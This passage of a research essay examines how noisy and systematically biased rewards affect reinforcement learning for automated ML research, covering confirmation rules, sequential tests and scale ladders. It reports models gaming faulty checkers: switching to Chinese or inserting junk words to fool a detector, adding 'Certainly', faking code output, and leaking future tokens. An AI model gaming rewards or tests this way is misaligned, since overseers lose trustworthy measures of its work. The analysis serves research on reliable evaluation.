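Seven rounds of single runs achieve slightly more than one round of 13 runs per arm, using about half as many runs per idea. So training can work with verdicts that are far too noisy to decide whether to accept a particular idea. Real research is less favourable because each improvement helps only once, so the model has to learn which kinds of ideas tend to work. The remaining good ideas may also have smaller effects.

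Reinforcement learning uses the rejected ideas too. If an accepted idea earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, then

expected reward = tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p

Raising the share of good ideas by 10 percentage points raises the expected reward by 0.10 with a perfect verifier, but by only 0.026 with single runs. Using single runs multiplies the learning signal by t − f, which is 0.26.

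Most of the studies below use a training method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model gives several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. Subtracting the average removes the constant f. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the factor somewhat. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that random errors multiply the gradient, which sets the direction and size of the weight update, by

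(t − f) × σ/σ′

where σ is the standard deviation of correct rewards and σ′ that of the noisy ones. With single runs, this is 0.27 if half of the ideas are good, but only 0.11 if 5% are. A correct reward makes a rare good idea stand out from its group, whereas a noisy one also rewards about half of the bad ideas.

Random error averages out over many ideas. Suppose a model proposes two kinds of changes, and every change of the first kind helps while none of the second kind do. After 100 single-run verdicts on each kind, the average rewards are about 0.76 and 0.50, a difference of four standard errors. The model can learn to prefer the first kind even though no single verdict is reliable.

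Training a model on experiment outcomes as if they were proofs works only if the errors in those outcomes aren't systematic, meaning that their probability doesn't depend on any property of the idea other than whether it is good. If bugs in the evaluation always favour one kind of change, training on more outcomes will only teach the model to propose that kind more often.

### How much random error is harmless?

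Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the share of correct answers p changes when GRPO trains on randomly wrong rewards. In the simplest version of their model,

rate of change of p = η (t − f) p²(1 − p)²/σ′

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except t − f is positive, so the model improves if t is greater than f and gets worse if t is smaller. Noise slows the improvement without changing where it ends, which they summarise as "rate, not fate". By their rule of thumb, a factor of 0.5 requires about twice as many training steps, so a factor of 0.26 would require about four times as many.

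They tested this on a model with 3 billion weights that writes Python programs. They flipped verdicts at random and trained each version five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| t | f | t − f | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
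| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction changes where the theory predicts. At 0.3, the value closest to that of a single-run experiment, the model made between a quarter and two fifths of the normal progress. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the results can't show whether the noisy versions would eventually have caught up, because training always stopped after 1,410 steps.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that models trained on noisy rewards would not catch up if training includes a KL penalty, a common term that discourages the model from moving far from its starting version. Noise weakens the reward but not the penalty, so training settles at a lower accuracy however long it lasts. Rad and colleagues find the same thing when they add the penalty to their own theory, so the two theories don't conflict.

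The measured losses vary far more than either theory suggests. El Mansouri and colleagues trained several models on mathematics problems with the same reward errors (t = 0.6 and f = 0.3). Llama-3.2-3B reached a final accuracy of 52.6%, compared with 52.8% when trained with correct rewards, but Qwen3-4B reached only 24.9%, compared with 52.2%.

Extra compute may not close the gap either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that two small models trained with noisy rewards still did worse than with accurate rewards, even when they made many more attempts per problem, and that the benefit of extra attempts diminished sharply. It also found that wrongly rejecting good answers did more damage than wrongly accepting bad ones, the opposite of what the table above suggests. Making more attempts per problem isn't the same as training for longer, so this is only a partial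 test of "rate, not fate".

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, are more optimistic. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on short programming problems. In their main experiment, each error reversed the verdicts on the whole group of answers the model gave to a problem. With 20% of groups reversed, the score was within 1 point of the 89.0 reached with correct verdicts, and with 30% it was about 2 points lower. The title is stronger than the evidence, because the 95% interval at 20% extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

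When the errors affected each answer separately, an error rate of only 10% lowered the best score by 3 to 5 points, though each setting was run with only one or two seeds. Machine learning experiments are closer to this case, because each idea has its own training run and chance affects each run separately.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier reports that a model learned mathematics almost as well from wrong answer keys as from correct ones. They rechecked those keys and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After removing these, they found that training on wrong keys gave scores 8 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones, and no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box.

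They also corrected 600 examples from a data set for turning questions into database queries, 62% of which contained human errors. Training on the uncorrected examples lowered accuracy by 5% to 12% across five models.

The wrong answer keys in this study came from the model's own mistakes, so the model was rewarded each time it repeated a frequent mistake. Random errors in the keys would sometimes have punished that mistake. Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the apparent contradictions between studies to differences in the type of error.

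*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong ones, but found that scores stayed close to normal in most settings with up to 30% wrong answers. Some combinations of model and subject tolerated 70%, while others got worse at 50%. Part of the disagreement is about how large a loss counts as harmless, since Zhu and Kang measured a loss of only 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 model-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a model from the Qwen family.

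### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors in the reward. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can always check the answer, and built specific faults into the reward. With correct rewards, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

Moderate random errors only delayed learning. Systematic rejections of correct answers also only delayed it, even when the program rejected every answer in English. In that case, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector.

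Rewards that systematically accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. When the reward also accepted roughly right answers, nearly every wrong answer passed after about 50 steps. Accuracy then barely affected the reward, and the models stopped improving. When any answer containing the word "Certainly" passed, the models added the word to otherwise normal solutions and again stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they wrote imitation code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

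Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how common the rewarded behaviour is before training and whether answers that show it are better or worse than average. Rewarding a common behaviour that goes with wrong answers leads to collapse. The overall error rate predicts the result poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides, but it led to worse results because it pushed the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

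Machine learning experiments can have similar faults. A change that lets a language model see the next token before predicting it gives an excellent validation loss but a useless model. A change that helps only in very short runs does improve the results of those runs, but it will also pass every time if the experiments are that short.

If developers reward a model for setting records, it can learn to exploit random variation by proposing unstable training methods, because an idea can change the noise as well as the average score. Suppose the record is 2.5 noise floors above the current script's average. A useless idea with the usual noise beats the record 0.6% of the time, but one that makes training three times as variable beats it 20% of the time.

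### An automated executor for research ideas

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the results of its own machine learning ideas, which a program carried out. Three of these researchers had run the earlier study in which AI-written ideas looked much less promising once experts carried them out.

The automated executor takes ideas written in ordinary language. For each idea, a language model writes ten versions of the code changes, and it can revise a version up to twice if it can't be applied to the existing code. The executor uses the first version that can be applied, finds free graphics processors, runs the experiment and records the score. A change that can be applied may still crash or do something different from what the idea describes.

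Si and colleagues set up two research problems. The first is to improve a script that pretrains a language model with 124 million weights. The reward is one divided by the validation loss after a fixed training time. The second is to improve a GRPO script that post-trains a model with 1.5 billion weights to solve mathematics problems. The reward is the highest validation accuracy at any point during training, which favors methods whose accuracy fluctuates more.

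They kept the evaluation code out of the executor's reach. During development, several changes had leaked future tokens to the model, so the final evaluation made the model predict one token at a time.

Most ideas from the best models ran successfully. In the pretraining environment, 90% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 50 ideas ran when it wrote the code itself, and 78% ran when GPT-5 wrote it. In the post-training environment, the corresponding rates were 84% and 42%.

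Before training any model on the results, Si and colleagues used the executor for an evolutionary search. In each of ten rounds, they gave a language model earlier ideas with their scores, and it generated variations on the successful ones as well as new ideas.

| | Baseline | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: validation accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
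| Pretraining: time to reach the target loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

Luck is unlikely to explain the 21-point gain in post-training, but the 0.6-point lead over the best human result, from a Stanford course, means little because the 69.4% is the best result from about 500 ideas, each judged by its highest score. The winning method used a simpler update rule than GRPO's, with carefully tuned settings, so much of the gain may come from a baseline that was poorly suited to the task.

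For pretraining, Si and colleagues reran the winning script to measure its training time, so the 19.7 minutes don't depend on one run's lucky score. The speedup is substantial, but the human record from a public competition is still more than nine times as fast. Only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

They did not test whether any of the ideas also work in larger models or on other data, and they name this as a limitation.

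### A higher average without a better best idea

Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion weights, to propose ideas. Each training step tested 256 ideas for post-training or 128 for pretraining, and ideas that failed to run got a reward of zero. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 for post-training and from 0.194 to 0.246 for pretraining. The best reward in each batch fluctuated without a clear upward trend, and the model converged on a few simple ideas.

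The rising average doesn't show that the ideas got better, because it combines two quantities:

average reward = share of ideas that run × average score of those ideas

The unmodified post-training script scores 0.480, well above the average reward even at the end of training. If every idea that ran had scored the same as that script, the whole improvement could be explained by the share of ideas that run rising from 53% to 71%. For pretraining, a rise from 63% to 80% would be enough.

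In the pretraining task, a crash earns a reward of 0, the baseline's loss of 3.255 earns 0.307, and the best idea in the whole search, with a loss of 3.141, would earn 0.318. Turning a crash into a baseline result therefore adds about 27 times as much reward as turning a baseline result into the best one, so the most reliable way to increase the reward is to propose changes that are easy to code. Si and colleagues found that ideas with longer reasoning behind them ran less often, and that the model's reasoning quickly got shorter during training.

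These crashes are systematic rejections because they mostly affect complicated ideas. The model learned to avoid such ideas, much as Egashira and colleagues' model learned to avoid English. That model could still give correct answers, but a model that avoids complicated ideas may never propose the best ones.

Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer outputs, penalising similarity to earlier ideas, and showing the model previous results. They saw no clear gains in early training and stopped these runs.

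They also point out that average reward is the wrong goal for research, where one breakthrough is worth more than many safe ideas. If a model has a 1% chance of proposing a breakthrough and its other ideas fail, a batch of 128 ideas has a 72% chance of containing at least one breakthrough. A model that always proposes the same small improvement gets a higher average reward but never finds a breakthrough. Average reward makes more sense for a theorem prover that trains on thousands of different statements, because every additional theorem it proves counts.

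### Predicting results instead of running experiments

Testing 128 pretraining ideas at once took 1,024 graphics processors. A predictor that estimates which ideas will work could provide a reward with far less compute. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests a predictor that reads two research ideas and predicts which one performs better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas and results come from conference papers, with 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. All test pairs appeared after the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, the underlying model.

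A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 that could search for related papers was right on 77% of the test pairs. On language processing ideas, it scored 64.4%, while human experts scored 48.9%, no better than chance. Leading models without this fine-tuning also did no better than chance, even with the same paper search. On unpublished ideas, some written by an AI agent, the fine-tuned system scored 63.6%.

The predictor's 64% accuracy matches that of a comparison with one run per arm when the true difference is half the noise floor. So for very small improvements, the predictor could be about as informative as an experiment. For larger ones, an experiment is better. Researchers can also repeat an experiment, whereas rerunning the predictor mostly repeats the same mistake. A model trained on its predictions could therefore learn to write ideas that merely look successful. The predictor passed tests of whether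 it relied on superficial cues such as an idea's complexity, but nobody had trained a model to exploit it.

The predictor also inherits errors from the papers it learns from. If 10% of the published comparisons showed the wrong winner because of random noise, the test would understate the predictor's accuracy. Even a perfect predictor of true effects would score only 90%, and a measured accuracy of 77% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 84%.

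Systematic errors have the opposite effect. If researchers often tune their new method more carefully than the baseline, the predictor can learn which kinds of methods tend to win such unfair comparisons. The test pairs come from papers with the same bias, so learning this pattern would raise its score. The 63.6% on unpublished ideas is therefore a better guide to its value as a reward than the 77%, although those ideas may also have been harder to judge.

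## Which procedures make an experiment a more reliable check, and what do they cost?

Repeated runs, stricter thresholds, fresh data and larger models make a keep-if-better loop less likely to accept an idea that doesn't help. They deal with different errors, and nearly all of them use compute that could have tested more ideas.

### A second run for small gains

*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that share their results and regroup when progress stalls. One of the team's tasks is to improve Karpathy's autoresearch script. If a candidate beats the incumbent's recorded score by more than two noise floors, the system accepts it immediately. If the lead is smaller, the system trains the candidate again with a new seed and accepts it only if this run also beats the recorded score. It doesn't rerun the incumbent.

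With a threshold of two noise floors, 8% of useless ideas pass on the first run, because the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.41 noise floors. Another 42% get a second run, and most of them pass, because the second run is compared with the same recorded score as the first, and a score that one useless idea has beaten is probably a poor one. If the incumbent's score is a random draw, about 34% of useless ideas pass in total.

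| True effect of the idea | Incumbent's recorded score | Accepted after one run | Accepted by AutoScientists' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | random draw | 50% | 34% |
| One noise floor | random draw | 76% | 65% |
| None | lucky by one noise floor | 16% | 3% |
| One noise floor | lucky by one noise floor | 50% | 26% |

In the earlier example with 1,000 ideas, of which 50 help, the rule would raise the share of accepted ideas that help from 7% to only 9% if the incumbent's score were a random draw. Rerunning the incumbent for the second comparison would lower the 34% to 29%. A long search usually has a lucky incumbent, and the rule works much better against one, but it then also rejects three quarters of the helpful ideas. The rule adds at most 0.4 runs per useless idea on average.

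Gao and colleagues also measured the noise floor of these five-minute runs, and found 0.0010 bits per byte from pairs of runs in one session and 0.0007 from a separate set of reruns. The gain of 0.003 in the batch-size example is three to four times the noise floor, so the system would accept it without a second run. The drop of 0.028 in the published autoresearch session is about 28 to 40 times the noise floor, which leaves little doubt that most of it was real.

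In one logged session of 75 experiments, seven changes passed the rule and lowered the score from 0.9948 to 0.9777. Halving the batch size lowered it most, by 0.0090, and widening the model lowered it by 0.0036. Together, these two changes account for about three quarters of the improvement. If the noise floor is taken as 0.0010, the other five improvements were each less than twice the noise floor, and three were below it.

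The second run stopped only one of the six candidates that reached it. The five passes are weak evidence that these changes help, because about 63% of useless ideas that reach the second run would also pass it when the incumbent's score is a random draw. Detecting an effect of 0.0004, the smallest accepted gain, with 80% power would take between 44 and 89 runs per arm, so testing one change this way would take more runs than the whole session.

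Gao and colleagues removed several parts of the system to see which ones mattered, but not the confirmation rule, so its contribution to the results is unknown. They count seven more improvements in a second session that started from the finished script, but one of these was only a new measurement of that script.

### Significance rules for records

Some competitions require a statistical test to confirm a claimed record. In the nanoGPT speedrun, the public contest whose human record Si and colleagues used for comparison, entrants train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. The rules in *modded nanogpt*, the project's page, require enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. Entrants may not change the training or validation data.

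This test compares an average with a fixed number, so entrants don't have to run a second arm or beat an earlier result that may have been lucky. If they estimate the noise from their own runs, three runs must average 4.0 noise floors below the target, eight runs 1.1, and sixteen runs 0.65. Training slightly longer usually gives a larger margin, so entrants can choose between longer runs and more runs.

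The 1% error rate holds only if entrants decide in advance how many runs to do. Someone who checks the result after each run and stops once p drops below 0.01 has many chances to pass. Even a script whose true average is exactly 3.28 would eventually pass with near certainty if the entrant kept adding runs. Prime Intellect prevented this by fixing the number of runs at eight for its agents. Passing the p < 0.01 test also doesn't show which of several changes made a script faster.

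In OpenAI's Parameter Golf, another training competition, entrants must beat the old record by at least 0.005 nats (a unit of loss) and provide evidence at p < 0.01, according to its guide to *record submissions*. The minimum keeps a series of tiny lucky gains from lowering the record. It also excludes real improvements smaller than 0.005 nats, unless an entrant combines several of them.

In practice, speedrun entrants fully test only some of their ideas. One competitor's account, *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), describes screening each idea with one run, which eliminated about a third, and then giving the rest eight runs each. One design trained 15% faster but missed the target loss by 0.04, far more than the noise. If the screening run doesn't count towards the eight, testing 100 ideas this way takes about 640 runs instead of 800.

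The competitor also required every change to the model's design to leave its output exactly the same before the first training step, usually by setting new components to zero. This is one of the few parts of an experiment that resemble a proof check, because the result is a clear pass or fail. Comparing the outputs takes almost no compute and can catch some coding errors, but it doesn't test whether the new component works as intended once training begins.

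### Tests that can stop early

Sequential tests let researchers check the results as often as they like without raising the false positive rate. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes one for agents that rewrite their own instructions. The agent answers the same questions with the old and new instructions, and the test uses only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong.

The test works like a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1. For each question on which the old and new instructions differ, it bets half its current wealth that the new ones win. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The agent adopts the new instructions if the wealth reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins if there is one loss. If the change is useless, the bets are fair at best, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability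 of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1/20, however often the agent checks.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models whose instructions contained one deliberately harmful sentence. A simple rule that accepted any higher score made about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no improvement on fresh questions. PACE removed the harmful sentence and changed nothing else, and it used about 18% fewer evaluations because it stopped early. When no real gain was available, the simple rule adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE adopted fewer than one on average.

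Removing the harmful sentence raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so this was an easy case for a strict test. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did just as well. When the available gain was only 18 points, PACE gained 14, while the simple rule gained all 18 but also accepted some harmful changes.

Smaller gains are even harder to detect. With 40 questions, PACE accepts the new version only if it is at least eight questions ahead, a fifth of the set. More questions would not always help, because betting half the wealth each time shrinks it in the long run unless the new version wins at least 63% of the questions on which the two versions differ. An instruction that wins 60% of them is better than the old one, but its wealth tends towards zero. A smaller bet would fix this, but detecting large gains would then take more questions.

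PACE measures variation between questions, not between training runs. To use it on a training script, researchers would have to treat each pair of runs as one bet. An idea whose true effect equals the noise floor wins 76% of pairs, so it would need more than 20 pairs on average. A fixed test at the 5% level needs about 13 runs per arm for 80% power. The bets use only which run won and ignore the margin, which wastes information when each result takes a whole training run.

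### An error budget for the whole search

PACE's guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so 100 useless candidates could produce five false acceptances on average. The guarantee also doesn't cover cases where an agent reuses the same questions to design its next candidate.

Sargsyan's system addresses both problems. It uses the LORD rule described earlier to limit the false discovery rate over the whole sequence of ideas, and the software makes it impossible to test an idea without updating the error budget. The agent writes the code that improves the model, but a fixed program loads the validation data and runs the statistical test. Each idea gets its own part of the validation data.

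Sargsyan also built a sandbox in which the validation files don't exist while the agent's code runs. The code could not read them even when it had their exact location. The sandbox is still separate from the main system, and it can't hide a public data set that the code can get from a software library.

The strict thresholds require many runs. In Sargsyan's illustration, the first idea has to pass at a level of 0.00027. Detecting an effect the size of the noise floor with 80% power then takes about 37 runs per arm, compared with 13 at the usual 5% level. After the first discovery, the threshold loosens to about 0.0025, which still requires 27 runs per arm.

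Giving each idea its own validation data makes each measurement noisier. Autoresearch validates on about 21 million tokens. Splitting them among 100 ideas would leave 210,000 each and make the sampling error ten times as large, although part of that error cancels when both scripts are evaluated on the same text.

ZayxShawn tried a similar correction for multiple tests on PACE's task and found it too cautious. At its strictest setting, it missed even the improvement from removing the harmful sentence. Such a correction makes sense when every accepted idea becomes a published claim, but when a loop only has to produce a better script, rejecting a large improvement is usually worse than keeping a few useless lines.

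### A final test outside the search

A loop can also accept changes on weak evidence and leave the strict test until the end. He and colleagues compare automated research to fuzz testing, a way of finding software bugs by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. Fuzzing tools keep inputs that reach new parts of the program because they may lead to a bug. They use a separate check, such as whether the program crashes, to decide whether an input has found a bug.

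They propose the same division for research, with a quick score to guide the search and a protected test to certify discoveries. The protected test might use hidden data, an independent replication or a physical experiment, and the agent learns only whether a result passes, not a score it could optimize.

As evidence of the problem, He and colleagues cite an analysis of MLE-bench, where agents submitted the solution with the best validation score. Choosing the one with the best test score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that difference is probably luck on the test data, because the best of many test scores is also subject to the winner's curse. The rest of the paper mainly proposes experiments that could show whether protected tests reduce false discoveries.

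The agents in AutoScientists used one data set to improve a method for predicting how mutations affect proteins. The rank correlation between predictions and measurements on that data set rose from 0.747 to 0.840. Gao and colleagues then froze the method and applied it to 217 data sets, where the average correlation rose from 0.657 to 0.700. This gain was about half as large but clearly real. Overfitting may not explain the whole difference between the two gains, since they had chosen the development data partly because the old method did poorly on it.

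A protected test of the total gain can take very few runs. The AutoScientists session described above improved the training script by at least 17 noise floors, so one new run each of the first and last scripts on unused text would be enough to confirm the improvement. This would not show which changes mattered. Hu and Tang's 64-question audit works the same way for loops that rewrite instructions.

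The protection also weakens if agents keep retrying the test until they pass. By the counting argument of Dwork and colleagues, guaranteeing an accuracy to within 1 percentage point takes 18,000 examples for one candidate chosen in advance, but about 53,000 after an agent has seen ten pass-or-fail verdicts. These are worst-case figures, but they show why the final test should be run rarely.

### A ladder of model sizes

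None of these tests shows whether an idea works in larger models. To find that out without training every idea at full size, labs take the ideas that do best in small experiments and test them in a series of larger ones. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes the work of Anthropic's Science of Scaling team similarly, as reducing uncertainty before using the compute.

Suppose a lab tests 1,000 ideas on a small model, then retests the best 50 with ten times the compute and the best three of those with a thousand times the compute.

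| Size of experiment | Ideas | Compute per run | Total compute | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 22% |
| Medium | 50 | 10 | 500 | 11% |
| Large | 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 67% |

The ladder uses 4,500 units of compute, while testing all 1,000 ideas at the largest size would use a million. The lab must also run the incumbent at each size, which adds 1,011 units. Experiments at the largest size then make up 73% of the total compute.

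Suppose again that 50 of the 1,000 ideas help by one noise floor, and that both the effect and the noise stay the same at the medium size. About 11 of the 50 ideas tested at the medium size would then be helpful, as would about two of the three tested at the largest size. A sequence of single runs can therefore narrow a pool of mostly useless ideas to a shortlist of mostly helpful ones, though it eliminates about 48 of the 50 helpful ideas along the way. If half of the helpful ideas stopped working at the medium size, only 1.3 of the three finalists would help on average.

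Repeating runs takes far more compute for large experiments than for small ones. Two more runs for each of the 1,000 small experiments would take 2,000 units and double the number of helpful ideas in the top 50 from 11 to 22. Two more runs for each of the three finalists and the incumbent would take 8,000 units. So the lab usually has to judge the most important comparison from single runs, which are reliable only if the remaining differences are large compared with the noise.

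### Stricter rules over whole runs

Rejecting more useless changes doesn't necessarily lead to a better final result. In a pre-registered study of loops that rewrite instructions, Hu and Tang compared the usual rule, which accepts any measured gain, with stricter ones. One, select-then-confirm, uses half of the selection questions to pick the best candidate and the other half to check that it beats the current instructions. Another uses a pilot run to estimate how likely a measured gain is to be real.

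With 16 selection questions, select-then-confirm scored 1.6 points below the usual rule on average, and the pilot-based rule 2.1 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results don't show that these rules are worse in general. But the rules were significantly worse in some settings. With the larger model on TREC, select-then-confirm scored below the usual rule in all eight comparisons, by an average of 6.4 points.

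An ordinary significance test at the 5% level did much worse on TREC, ending 7.4 points below the usual rule with the smaller model and 12.3 points below with the larger one. With 16 questions, a candidate has to get at least five more right than the incumbent to pass this test, an apparent gain of 31 points, and most real improvements are smaller.

The usual rule was also less risky than it looks, probably because an incumbent with a lucky score is hard to replace, the lock-in described earlier. Hu and Tang tried drawing new selection questions in every round, so that an old lucky score couldn't keep the incumbent in place. In the one setting they tested, with three seeds, this didn't raise the final gain.

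These results fit PACE's better than they first seem to. In PACE's main experiment with the mid-sized model, the simple rule reached the same final accuracy as the strict one, though it accepted useless changes along the way. The studies differ on whether useless changes reduce accuracy. ZayxShawn found that they lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points, while the losses in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs did not reappear in the pre-registered ones.

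Hu and Tang also found that calibrated thresholds improved single decisions on fresh questions, mainly because they led to fewer changes. Researchers should therefore use a strict test to find out whether a particular change works, but if they want only the best final version, a loose rule with a separate check at the end may be better. This evidence covers only instructions. In a training script, useless changes also make the code harder to understand, and some may do harm in larger models.

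### More ideas or better tests

The best way to divide a fixed number of runs depends on how much the ideas differ. Suppose a lab has 300 runs and wants one good idea. The table shows the winner's real advantage over the average candidate, measured in noise floors, under the bell-curve model of the winner's curse.

| Use of 300 runs | True effects spread half as widely as the noise | True effects spread twice as widely as the noise |
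|---|---|---|
| 300 ideas, 1 run each | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| 100 ideas, 3 runs each | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 30 ideas, 10 runs each | 0.9 | 4.0 |

When ideas differ a lot in quality, a single run is enough to recognize a very good one, and extra runs are more useful for testing new ideas. Repeated runs become more useful as the differences shrink. This will probably happen during a session that begins with a poorly tuned script, so an agent should test each idea more times as the remaining gains get smaller. The stronger agents in Prime Intellect's study did something like this when they reserved extra seeds for borderline changes.

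Researchers don't have to give every idea the same number of runs either. If they try 1,000 ideas once each and retest only the most promising, they can apply a much stricter test with a reasonable number of runs. This table uses the earlier example, in which 50 of the 1,000 ideas help by one noise floor. The retest uses 20 new runs of each retested idea, 20 of the incumbent, and a one-sided significance level of 1%.

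| Ideas retested | Total runs | Helpful ideas accepted | Useless ideas accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 50 | 2,020 | 9 | 0.4 |
| Best 250 | 6,020 | 24 | 2 |
| All 1,000, without the first screen | 20,020 | 40 | 10 |

Retesting only the best 50 ideas yields more than twice as many helpful ones per run as testing every idea thoroughly, and about 96% of the accepted ideas do help. A search can be worth running even if nearly all its apparent successes are false, as long as researchers confirm the best ones with new runs. Fuzz testing is similarly useful even though most of its inputs never reveal a bug.

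The confirmation must exclude the run that put the idea on the shortlist, because most shortlisted ideas got a lucky score in that run. The approach also misses most of the helpful ideas. This matters little if agents can easily propose more of them, but it is a serious problem for a lab looking for one rare idea whose benefit barely shows in a small experiment.

### Compute and the pace of automated research

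If checking takes most of the compute, generating ideas faster can speed up research only to a limited extent. In the AutoScientists system, an experiment took 9.7 minutes on one graphics processor, including five minutes of training. Eliminating the agents' reasoning time and all other delays could at most double the pace. When a training run lasts weeks, agents' thinking time hardly matters, and even perfect agents would have to wait for the result.

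Some checks need only part of the training process. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. This loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, so a lab can compare pretraining methods before running that stage. Anthropic's individual training runs are also smaller than many people assumed. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports from a post by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder. A lab can still be short of compute because, as noted earlier, its experiments can use more in total than the final run.

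*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI currently speeds up engineering work by a factor of 1.6, but AI progress overall by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. One reason is that better algorithms depend on compute for experiments as well as on labour. Another is that engineering is only part of the labour.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks progress could be much faster. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

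The compute that checks require doesn't rule this out, because large effects need few runs. An idea that improves the score by five noise floors is obvious from a single run of each version. Agents that proposed better ideas would also waste fewer runs on useless ones, and a more efficient training method would reduce the compute that later experiments need. Large-scale checks would still take a lot of compute, even for a breakthrough. In the ladder above, a single idea that looked certain to work would still need 2,000 units for one large run of the new version and one of the incumbent, twice as much as all 1,000 small experiments.
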